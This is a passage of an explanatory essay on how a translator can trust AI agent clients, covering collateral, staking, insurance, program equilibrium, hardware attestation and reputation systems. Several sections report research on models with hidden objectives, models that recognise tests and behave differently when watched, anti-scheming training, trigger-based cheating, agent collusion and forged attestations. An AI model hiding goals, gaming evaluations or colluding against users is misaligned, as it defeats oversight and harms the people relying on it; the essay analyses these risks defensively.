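An AI agent generally can't legally own property, though it can control a cryptocurrency wallet, so a deposit from "the agent" usually belongs to its operator. This mostly helps a translator who is worried about the AI's unknown goals. If the operator is a publisher, it almost certainly wants its $10,000 back, and it can supervise the agent, correct its instructions or replace it.

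The arrangement is weaker if the agent pursues its own goals, since it is risking someone else's money. The deposit then restrains the agent only if the operator would notice a likely breach in time to stop it, or if the agent expects the operator to cut its budget afterwards. If the operator has lost control of the agent, the deposit can compensate the translator but probably won't prevent a breach.

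When an agent controls its own wallet, losing the deposit reduces what it can do next. But if its creators are anonymous, the translator is unlikely to recover anything beyond the deposit, so she should ask for the whole $5,000 to be locked up before she starts.

### Staking, slashing and compute bonds

Some blockchains require the computers that confirm transactions to lock up money as collateral, called a stake. They can lose it by breaking the rules, which is called slashing. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) would apply the same method to AI agents that help turn assets into tradable digital tokens. One agent assesses the conduct of the others, and a smart contract enforces the penalties. A public log records which agent lost how much, and why. An agent that loses its whole stake may have to deposit a new one and pass another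 check before it can return.

Slashing is easiest to justify when the blockchain's records show the offence, for example when a computer has signed two contradictory versions of the same transactions. Whether an agent has done a job badly is a matter of judgement, so a mistaken evaluator could take an honest agent's stake. A missed payment under promise B would be easy to establish if the client paid on the blockchain.

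Hua and colleagues combine collateral from the agent with insurance. In their example, a user hires an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee can wait in escrow, but the agent needs the $10 to do the job, so escrow can't protect that money. The user pays an underwriter $0.20 to insure against its loss, and the agent deposits $1. If the agent does the job, it gets the dollar back. If it sends the money somewhere without permission, it can lose the dollar, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to an agreed limit. If the agent refuses to make the deposit, the job goes ahead only if the human user signs a statement accepting the full risk.

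A $1 stake cannot by itself deter an agent from stealing $10. If the policy covers the whole $10 and the underwriter keeps the stake, each theft costs the underwriter $9, so the underwriter breaks even on the $0.20 premium at about one theft in 45 jobs. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the underwriter has to know how reliable the agent is.

An agent could also put up a compute bond instead of money. It would pledge hours on the specialised processors that run AI models, or prepaid credits for using a model, and lose them if it broke its contract. Losing these could matter to an AI that cared little about its operator's money. If the credits were not transferable, the translator would have little reason to seize them, but she couldn't use them to replace a missing payment.

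Computing time is a poor store of value over five years. If its price halved every two years, a $10,000 compute bond would be worth about $5,000 after two years. With three payments left and *p* still at 0.5, the translator would need a bond worth $6,000. The contract could require the client to top up the bond whenever its value fell below the amount needed.

### Sureties and insurers

A client without spare cash can pay a surety, a firm that promises to pay if the client doesn't. The translator can then rely on a company she can sue, and that company has good reason to investigate the client before agreeing. A parent company's guarantee works much the same way, except that the parent might not charge for it.

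If Harbour has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing each year, the translator expects to lose about $1,314 of her $5,000, so a surety must charge at least that much on average, before interest, its own costs and any profit. That is well above the $750 it costs Harbour to deposit the money, so a client this risky is better off depositing its own cash if it has any. If the yearly chance is one in twenty, the expected loss falls to about $702. A surety therefore makes most sense for a fairly safe client that needs its cash for something else.

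Liability insurance is a different product and does much less for promise B. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reports that most of the AI-agent risk insurers carry is "silent coverage", meaning it falls under cyber, professional or general liability policies that were not priced with agents in mind. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Policies that expressly cover AI are starting to appear, but their terms are inconsistent. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several other contributors work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in stressing the gaps in existing policies.

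The insurance they discuss covers an operator's own losses and claims from people its agents have harmed. A liability policy might pay if an agent leaked the translator's unpublished manuscript, but it would not normally pay an ordinary debt that the operator had decided to ignore.

Even a claim for a genuine mistake could fail. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the business market for access to these models, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. But without technical logs, Trout and colleagues say, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the operator's configuration caused a loss. If an agent sent the translator's money to the wrong account, she could have to wait while the insurer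 and the operator argued about the cause.

Policies also contain aggregation clauses, which treat related losses as a single claim. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether insurers counted them as one event or two. Suppose a faulty update stops an operator's agents from paying 1,000 translators, each owed $5,000. If the insurer accepts the claim, treats the missed payments as one loss and has a limit of $1 million, each translator would get $1,000.

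*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) mentions proposals for mutual pools and decentralised systems of stakes. But for promise B, a surety bond that names the translator and pays out when an instalment is missed would be much more useful than a general certificate that the operator has AI insurance.

### How collateral fails

The deposit may be too small for what is at stake. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up on condition that the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth as a guarantee that they will free him. The gods leave him bound, and Tyr loses the hand. Fenrir had underestimated how badly they wanted him tied up. If the client in promise C has deposited $3,000 and a rival offers it $50,000 to withhold the endorsement, the client can forfeit the deposit and still come out $47,000 ahead.

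A huge deposit is not a good answer either. A $50,000 bond at 5% costs $2,500 a year, which is more than the yearly payment in promise B. An honest client would probably go elsewhere. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models stakes together with reputation, raises the possibility that excessive collateral could make honest work unprofitable.

The translator may also be tempted to make a false claim. If she could collect a whole $10,000 bond by reporting a missed payment, she would gain more from lying on the first day than from five years of honest payments. A careful client will refuse such terms. The contract can instead pay her only what the client still owes and send the rest to a charity that neither side controls. It can also require a bank record as proof and charge her a small fee for each claim, refunded if the claim succeeds. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar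 principle in a payment system where hostile buyers could make false complaints to use up the trust that supports honest sellers' payments. Its design limits the damage from a buyer's complaints to a fixed multiple of what that buyer has already paid honest sellers.

One deposit may back too many promises. If an operator's agents make promise B to a hundred translators and show each of them the same $10,000 balance, defaulting on everyone saves $500,000 and costs at most $10,000. No instance has to lie for this to happen, because each may be unaware of what the others have pledged. *AgentCity* (2026) includes a contract design that records a separate locked stake for each agent and each task. AgentValve reserves the necessary trust in the same step that approves a payment, so two payments can't rely on it at once. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes capping an agent's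 total outstanding penalties based on its robustness test results, but this helps only if all the copies share one cap. The translator should check that the deposit is locked for her job specifically, and that nobody can withdraw it or pledge it again before the job ends.

Finally, the holder may fail to act. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, so the threat came to nothing. *Williamson (1983)* (2016), a page of study notes, rejects Williamson's argument on related grounds, claiming that whether the holder executes or returns a hostage depends only on the holder's interest at that point. This is a bigger problem for a platform that would rather not penalise its largest customer than for the translator, who will accept the money she is owed. Automatic forfeiture removes that discretion, but it also punishes a client whose bank makes a mistake, so the contract should allow a couple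 of weeks to correct a missed payment.

The holder could also steal the deposit or go bankrupt. One safeguard is an account that releases money only when two of three parties sign, here Harbour, the translator and an arbitrator. Hua and colleagues describe a similar rule for an agent that handles a person's money, where the agent's signature counts only alongside one from the person or the underwriter. Neither Harbour nor the translator can take the deposit alone, but either could take it with the arbitrator's help, so before agreeing, the translator should check that the arbitrator isn't another agent run by Harbour's operator.

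## Inspecting the code, the weights or the running system

Escrow and collateral protect the translator even if she has no idea how the client's agent would behave without them. Inspection is a way to find that out in advance. If she could read the agent's program and see that it always pays after delivery, she would need a deposit much less. Game theorists have worked out what players can promise each other when their programs can be read, but today's AI agents only partly fit that theory.

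### Programs that read each other

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, it looks like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

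Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting. So both defect and earn 1, although both could have had 3.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once.

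This works only with an exact copy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce the same text.

Looser comparisons are easy to exploit. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Language models can write programs that read their opponents' code, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among those the models produced.

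Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, not to how its opponent is written. With a small probability, say 5%, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain and otherwise starts another, so there are about 19 nested runs on average. The last run cooperates, and all the others copy it.

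With the payoffs above, a program that always cooperates with this one earns 3. One that defects at random one time in ten earns about 2.91, and one that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.20, so even occasional defection lowers a program's payoff. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the approach to games with more players and to a wider range of bargains.

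Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program that searches all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

When this program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Most people don't expect this, because each program seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% guessed that both would defect. The programs cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is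 "both programs cooperate", and a proof of it would make it true, because each program cooperates once it finds one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put this theory into Lean, the proof-checking system that Ciliberto and colleagues used for their contracts.

Openness can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues show that two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, by the same logic. And a program that demands proof of cooperation will not cooperate with one whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that other program would have cooperated.

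### When one side is a person

The translator has no source code, so an AI can't run her or prove anything about her. But it can commit first and let her decide after reading the commitment. Suppose the AI publishes a program that cooperates if she has cooperated and defects if she hasn't. She then gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates. If the program cooperated whatever she did, she could defect and get 5. The program's action therefore has to depend on information about what she did, which in promise A means whether she delivered an adequate translation. Escrow has the same problem with its evaluator.

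Committing first also lets the AI set the terms. Suppose its program cooperates 40% of the time if the translator always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. She earns 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise, so she does better to accept, even though the AI then earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.2. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome, however lopsided, in which every player gets at least what the others could hold them down to. So even if the translator is certain that a client will keep its promise, she still has to decide whether the offer is good enough.

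Reading a program takes time and money as well. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which only one side can simulate the other, and doing so reduces the simulating side's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) gives an example where Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob has provided. If she trusts it, both gain 20 when it cooperates, but she loses 100 and Bob gains 100 when it defects.

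Suppose that declining gives both of them nothing, and that simulating the robot costs Alice 5. If she always simulated it, Bob would always send an honest robot, and she would waste the 5. If she never did, he would cheat. In the stable pattern, she simulates the robot 80% of the time and trusts it without checking the other 20%, while Bob sends a cheating robot 5% of the time. Cheating then earns Bob an average of 20% of 100, the same as honesty, and a simulation saves Alice an average of 5% of 100, the same as its cost.

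Halving the cost of inspection would halve the cheating. If a simulation cost more than about 16.7, Alice would do better to decline. If Bob wants Alice's trust, he therefore has a reason to make his robot easier to understand or to pay part of her costs. An honest client could likewise pay for an inspection of its agent, as long as the translator chooses the inspector.

### What published weights can tell her

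Someone reading a conventional program's code can, with patience, find the line that sends a payment. A language model's weights contain no such line, because training sets them instead of a programmer. No single weight means "pay the translator", and the model's behaviour comes from combining huge numbers of weights with the text it receives.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares understanding an AI from its weights to understanding a worm with only 302 neurons, whose workings researchers still mostly can't explain from a map of its connections. A commenter on the post objects that the map leaves out how strong the connections are. When an AI model's weights are published, every strength is known and anyone with enough computing power can run the model. This is an advantage over the worm, but people who can watch the model's behaviour may still not understand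 what produces it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, which is a reason to simulate it instead. A program that cooperated only after finding a proof would probably defect against every current language model.

Published weights let the translator identify a model exactly. A standard calculation turns the whole file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one of the numbers does. Operators can alter a model whose weights they hold, and Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of extra training completely removed such a model's safety guardrails. An operator could therefore use a heavily altered model under a well-known name. If the fingerprint of the file the operator has shown her matches that of the published file, whatever other people have learned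 about the published file applies to hers too, but she still doesn't know whether the agent writing to her is using it.

The weights also let outsiders test the model as often as they like, without the developer's knowledge, and examine its internal activity as it runs. With a closed model, the translator can only send messages and read the replies. Duclaux and colleagues call such limited access "partial transparency". In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, players who could learn more about each other were able to sustain more cooperation.

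They present this partly as a warning, because AI agents that understand one another well could collude against the people relying on them. If the client's agent and the escrow's evaluator run on the same model, the translator may be the only party who can't predict what the other two will do.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an inspector gives the agent 300 simulated translation jobs and it pays every time. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which gives roughly 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

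On promise A, a 1% failure rate costs the translator $30 on average, which she could easily add to her price. On promise B, if each of the five payments independently has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one fails.

These limits apply only to cases like the ones in the tests. Results from three hundred jobs at $3,000 are weak evidence about a job worth $50,000, or about the fifth year of a debt to someone the client no longer needs. If 2% of real jobs are of a kind the inspector never thought to include, and the agent defaults on all of those but no others, it would pass every test and still default on 2% of real jobs. A dishonest operator could also train a model to cheat only when it sees a rare signal, and ordinary testing would probably miss this.

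The statistics also hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real jobs. Suppose an agent cheats unless it recognises that it is being tested. If it mistakes one test in a hundred for a real job, 300 tests will catch it about 95% of the time. If it mistakes only one in a thousand, they will catch it about 26% of the time. A few very realistic tests may therefore be more useful than thousands of obvious ones.

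### Hidden goals and recognised tests

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well inspectors can find goals that a model doesn't reveal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. A translator dealing with a closed model has the same limited access as the fourth team, with less time and expertise.

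*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked directly. Tools that worked well on their own often helped less when an AI agent used them to investigate. In both studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could confirm when somebody had found it. Nobody has that certainty about a commercial agent, and a goal that arose by accident in training could be harder or easier to spot than a planted one.

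There is also direct evidence that models recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to tell tests from real deployment.

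So a clean test record is good evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against deliberate deception. It can still help the translator, since many broken promises probably come from confusion or a badly written prompt, and tests are good at finding these problems.

### Showing which system is running

Even a thorough inspection is useless if the operator then runs something else. Trusted hardware addresses this through attestation. The processor runs the program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter. It calculates the program's fingerprint and signs a statement containing it, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature, calculate the fingerprint of the published program and see whether it matches the one in the statement.

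In 2024, a team from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots used this method to show that an AI agent called TEE_HEE had sole control of its Twitter account. People had no way to confirm that earlier agents, including Truth Terminal, were really acting alone, because their creators also held the passwords. The builders handed an email account and a Twitter account over to a program in sealed hardware, which then did the following:

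1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
2. It changed the Twitter account's password and linked email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.
3. It produced an attestation that included the account's name, which it could do only after taking control.

The agent then posted every thirty minutes. It also had an Ethereum wallet whose private key the program had created inside the hardware and never sent out. To confirm all this, an outsider would have to read the published code, build the program from it and compare fingerprints. This is harder because the team's announcement still has "TODO" in place of several links.

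If the hardware and the code worked as intended, nobody else, including the builders, could post from the account for seven days. The program then revealed the login details so that the builders could recover the account. They could have switched off the machine at any time.

The attestation didn't cover the language model. The agent sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various models, and the team trusted it to return genuine answers. Someone who altered those answers could have steered the account without learning the password. An operator could avoid this by running the model inside sealed hardware too, and a user could then check the model's own fingerprint. Schlegel and Sun cite tests on Nvidia chips in which sealed hardware slowed models by no more than 7%.

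None of this shows that the agent means well. Hu and colleagues point out that a flawed agent can be more dangerous when it is sealed off from interference, because nobody can step in to correct it. If a language model decides whether the translator gets paid, attestation proves only that no person will overrule its decision.

The translator gains more if the promise is part of the ordinary code around the model. A sealed program could hold the $3,000, pay her when an agreed judge approves the translation, and block every other payment until the deadline. The model could still write the emails and choose the books, but it couldn't move the money. A programmer could read the payment rule in a few minutes, and attestation would show that this code was running. The client would then have committed first with a readable program, as in the theory. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock uses a similar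 division.

Unlike a smart contract, the sealed program can open files and read web pages, so it could check the word count itself. But it usually runs on one machine. If that machine fails, the key may be lost and the $3,000 with it, so it is safer to keep the money in a smart contract and use the sealed program only to check the work.

### Attacks on the hardware

Schlegel and Sun list older attacks that revealed a sealed program's secrets through its timing or memory use. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* used a device costing less than $50 to get around protections on Intel and AMD servers. *WireTap* extracted the key that an Intel server uses to sign attestations. *TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to newer machines, including those with Intel TDX, the technology behind TEE_HEE, using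 equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a signing key can produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in sealed hardware.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to withstand that. But the translator needs protection from the client, who may own the machine. Spending $1,000 and a good deal of skill to avoid one $3,000 payment is barely worthwhile, but the client would save $300,000 if the same forged attestation convinced a hundred translators. The translator should give an attestation much more weight if the machine is in the data centre of a large cloud company that has no stake in her job.

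### Prompts, tools and memory

The same weights can produce a reliable client or a bad one. An operator might tell the agent to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, or to keep costs as low as possible, and the fingerprint of the weights would be the same. An inspection therefore has to include everything that shapes what the agent does:

| Part of the agent | How to check it | What could change later |
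|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare fingerprints | The operator retrains or replaces the model |
| Prompt | Read it, and include it in the attested program | The operator edits it, if it is outside the attested program |
| Tools and accounts | Read the list of what the agent can use | A provider withdraws a tool or changes how it works |
| Memory | Read it when signing | Any new message can add to it, including one from an attacker |

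Memory is the hardest part to control. Hu and colleagues note that current agents learn from experience by storing feedback in memory, not by changing their weights. So an agent's fingerprint can stay the same for three years while its behavior changes because of what it has read. Freezing the memory would prevent this, but an agent that can't record her delivery isn't much use as a client.

For promise A, the translator can ask for an attestation just before she starts and another just before she delivers, and stop work if they differ in a way the client can't explain. Promise B is harder, because its operator will almost certainly replace the model before the last payment. Harbour could agree to provide an attestation each year, with the whole remaining debt falling due if the payment rule has changed. The agreement should let Harbour replace the model freely, since otherwise it would have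 to keep a retired model running for five years to make the five payments.

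## Reading an AI's track record

A translator who can't inspect an AI agent may still be able to find out how it has treated other people. A good record is evidence that its owner behaves well, and it gives the owner a reason to keep doing so. But the record doesn't help the translator much unless it belongs to whoever will decide whether to pay her.

### What a good name is worth

So far the translator has had to guess *V*, the value of the future dealings that a promiser would lose. A formula makes the guess easier to check. Suppose other people's trust earns a client *m* dollars a month, and a dollar next month is worth *d* dollars to it today. Economists call *d* a discount factor. If a breach ends all of that trust, the client loses *m* next month, which is worth *md* today, then another *m* the month after, worth *md*², and so on:

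*V* = *md* + *md*² + *md*³ + …

Multiplying the sum by *d* gives the same sum without its first term. So *V* − *dV* = *md*, and therefore

*V* = *m* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If *m* is $500 and *d* is 0.99, *V* is $49,500. That is far more than the $3,333 needed to hold a client to promise A, or the $5,556 needed for promise B, when a breach has a 90% chance of being punished.

But this assumes that the client's identity lasts forever. Suppose it has a 10% chance each month of being retired, after which its reputation earns nothing. Future income is then worth less because the identity may not be around to receive it. The discount factor falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, and *V* falls to about $4,090, which still covers promise A but not promise B. *V* covers promise B only if the chance of retirement is below about 7.3% a month. A typical model lasts fourteen months on average, which means a chance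 of about 7.1% a month, just under that limit.

Whether retirement costs this much depends on who receives the income afterwards. If a publisher owns the account and collects the profit whichever model is running, replacing the model costs the publisher nothing and *V* is back at $49,500. An owner who can sell a trusted name has another reason to protect it.

If the AI is pursuing its own goals, whether it keeps promise B depends on how much it cares about its successor's income. The income after retirement is worth about $45,400 today, so an AI that valued a successor's dollar at only slightly over 3% of its own would have enough at stake to keep the promise. But nobody can measure how much an AI values its successor's income. A successor with different goals might also spend the money on something the old model would have opposed, and then the old model would have no reason to protect that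 income.

### Trust has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked where *m* comes from when customers can't judge quality before they buy. If competition pushes the price down to cost, a seller earns nothing from repeat business, so it loses nothing if it's caught selling bad goods. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, and the value of all the future premiums has to exceed what the seller could save by cheating once. Competing sellers will spend some of that premium on advertising or distinctive premises, which would be worthless to them if their customers left. A customer who sees this spending has some reason to think the seller plans to stay.

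The same reasoning applies to a client. To make promise A safe, the client has to gain about $34 a month from being trusted at *d* = 0.99, and about $408 at *d* = 0.891. So a translator who bargains away nearly all of a short-lived client's profit also weakens the client's reason to pay her. An agent with a new wallet and a template website has spent almost nothing that it would lose by disappearing.

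### The last job and the patient impostor

Even a large *V* shrinks as a model's retirement approaches. Once Anthropic has given 60 days' notice of the retirement, an agent that ran on that model and cared only about its own income would have about $985 of future trust to lose. The notice helps operators plan, but such an agent could also use it to work out when its reputation will stop mattering.

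In a longer version of Myerson's two-round game, a promise about the last round is worthless, which seems to make every earlier promise worthless too. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about what kind of player the other side is can prevent this. Their example is a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Most stores would rather let a competitor in than fight a price war, but a few always fight. An ordinary store may fight its first competitors anyway, so that later ones mistake it for one that always fights and stay out.

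The same applies to a client that plans to buy ten translations, each from a different translator who can see its record. Each translator could earn $1,800 elsewhere, so she accepts only if she has at least a 60% chance of receiving her $3,000. The client gains $500 from a job it pays for and $3,500 from one it doesn't. The translators think there is a 5% chance that the client is honest and always pays. Otherwise it is an impostor that pays only when paying benefits it, and a single default would expose it.

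An impostor will certainly cheat on the last job, so the last translator has to be 60% sure that the client is honest. The one before her needs to be only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, sure, because an impostor will sometimes pay her to be trusted again. With *n* jobs left, the required probability is 0.6ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for ten jobs. So the first translator accepts. An impostor pays for the first four jobs, then cheats on the fifth about 38% of the time.

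The first four translators are safe even though the client is probably an impostor. But their payments are no evidence to the fifth translator that the client is honest, because an impostor would have made them too. The chance that the client is honest is still 5%, and it rises to only about 8% if the client also pays for the fifth job.

A clean record is much more informative if an impostor would already have had good reason to cheat. A translator should be wary when a client that has made many small payments on time suddenly places a large order on credit, because a patient impostor would do the same. An AI that expects to stop needing partners altogether would have the strongest reason to wait before cheating.

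### Starting again under a new name

A client that cheats can avoid the permanent loss of reputation assumed so far by returning under a new identity, which is known as whitewashing. It then loses only what it would have gained while it rebuilds trust. If newcomers earn nothing for their first six months, a client that gains $500 a month loses about $2,900, which is too little to deter it from breaking promise A. With a seven-month wait it would lose about $3,360, which is just enough. Promise B would need a twelve-month wait.

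Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, analysed this problem in large groups whose members meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Considerable cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. This is hard on honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model achieves significantly more cooperation.

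In the translators' case, suppose new clients can earn trust by paying for their first seven jobs in advance. Paying $3,000 one month early costs about $12.50 at 5% a year, so an honest newcomer's dues come to less than $90. Translators are safe during those seven jobs. But a client that has just kept $3,000 it owed can also pay the $90, start again as a newcomer, and cheat someone else on the eighth job. To deter this, the dues must cost every newcomer more than $3,000, including the honest ones.

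An entry fee could replace the dues and let people trust newcomers straight away, but it would keep out clients with only a little work to offer. Friedman and Resnick also discussed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. A company registration number is a rough version of this, although people can found new companies.

AI agents make the problem worse because an operator can create identities in bulk. If the dues consist only of waiting, it can open twenty accounts today and later have a replacement ready whenever one loses its good reputation. Such false identities under one party's control are called Sybil identities, and they can also praise one another. The translator should therefore give little weight to an account's age unless the account has spent that time doing something that takes money or substantial effort.

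### More business, more to steal

Even a genuine track record can make an AI more dangerous. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model an agent that sells a service and handles its customers' money. A higher score and a longer record both bring it more business. In each period it can work honestly, or it can steal some of that money and carry on with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A better reputation means the agent would lose more future income by stealing, but it also gives the agent more money to steal.

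For a client, the equivalent of customers' money is work that translators have delivered but not yet been paid for. A new client might get one translator to deliver on credit. A client with an excellent record might have twenty unpaid translations at once, and could keep $60,000 worth of work without paying.

The model includes a stake that the agent loses if it steals. *Tempting the Agent* first works out how large this must be if the agent looks only at the current period. The symbols are:

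- *v*: the volume of business the agent handles
- θ: the share of that volume it could steal
- *f*: its honest fee, as a share of the volume
- κR: the fixed cost of starting again after a theft
- *a*: the cost of tying up one dollar of stake for the period
- κS: the stake, as a share of the volume

Stealing earns the agent θ*v* but costs it the stake, κS*v*, and the cost of starting again, κR. Honest work earns *fv* less the cost of tying up the stake, *a*κS*v*. The two are equal when

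κS = (θ − *f* − κR/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose θ = 0.5, *f* = 0.05, κR = 0.1, *v* = 1 and *a* = 0.02. The threshold is 0.35 / 0.98, or about 36% of the volume handled. If one unit of volume is $10,000, an agent with a stake at the threshold could steal $5,000, but would lose the stake of about $3,571 and spend $1,000 on starting again, leaving $429. Honest work would earn the same $429, a $500 fee minus $71 for tying up the stake.

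The required share rises with the volume. At $2,000 no stake is needed, since starting again costs as much as the agent could steal. At $20,000 the stake has to be about 41%, or $8,160. A deposit that was large enough when the client was new can therefore become too small because the client's good reputation attracts more volume. The threshold in the model is calculated at the largest volume that a perfect record could attract, so it covers every smaller one.

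The formula usually sets the stake higher than necessary because it leaves out the later income an agent keeps by staying honest. It also leaves out the cost of effort, which raises the stake needed. If good work costs the agent 2% of the volume, the threshold rises from 36% to about 38%.

### What changes when the agent looks ahead

The rest of the model lets the agent plan over an unlimited future. More reputation always makes the agent better off, so it is a real asset. Whether it makes the agent more honest depends on how much the agent values later income. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the answer comes from comparing θ, the share it can steal once, with *f* / (1 − *d*), the value of earning the honest fee indefinitely. (The model's discount factor plays the same role as *d*.)

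With a 5% fee and *d* = 0.99, the fees are worth five times the volume, while a theft yields half of it, so a better reputation makes stealing less tempting. A 10% monthly chance of retirement lowers *d* to 0.891 and so reduces *V*. The fees are then worth only about 46% of the volume, less than the 50% the agent could steal, so each improvement in its record makes stealing more tempting.

A stake of about 5% of the volume is enough to reverse this, so that a better reputation strengthens honesty again. But 5% may not be enough to prevent theft, because the comparison shows only whether the temptation grows or shrinks with reputation, not whether the agent steals.

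An agent has less reason to steal if a theft forces it to start again with no record. If it keeps its old identity with a lower score, part of its record survives and continues to bring in business. When the researchers solved the full model numerically, forcing a fresh start generally reduced the range of reputations at which stealing was the agent's best choice, as did larger stakes and greater patience. A platform that only deducts a few points from a cheating client therefore gives up much of the deterrent.

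The researchers prove that if an agent always stays honest, a larger stake never makes it put in more effort and may make it put in less, because tying up the money makes extra business less profitable. An agent with a higher score also tends to try less hard, since it has less to gain from improving, while one with a longer record tends to try harder. The researchers recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

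This theoretical model assumes that an agent's reputation responds predictably to what it does and that feedback reflects the quality of its work. Existing public ratings for AI agents are far from meeting either assumption.

### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a draft Ethereum standard for keeping such ratings on a blockchain. It comes from some of the same people as ERC-8183, the escrow standard, and its first registries went live in January 2026. It has three parts:

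| Registry | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, linked to a file describing its services | Anyone can register, and owners can transfer the token |
| Reputation | Scores from other users, with optional labels and evidence | Almost anyone can leave a score without having dealt with the agent |
| Validation | Independent checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating it or by attestation | Not in use on the main networks by mid-May 2026 |

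A translator could look up a client's agent in the registry before accepting a job and score it afterwards. The registry stores the scores but doesn't calculate an official reputation, so each reader chooses which reviewers and labels to include. The standard warns that someone could manipulate an average of all the scores using false identities.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, transaction costs and related payments. By then people had registered 173,473 agents and left about 155,000 ratings. The main results were:

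| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
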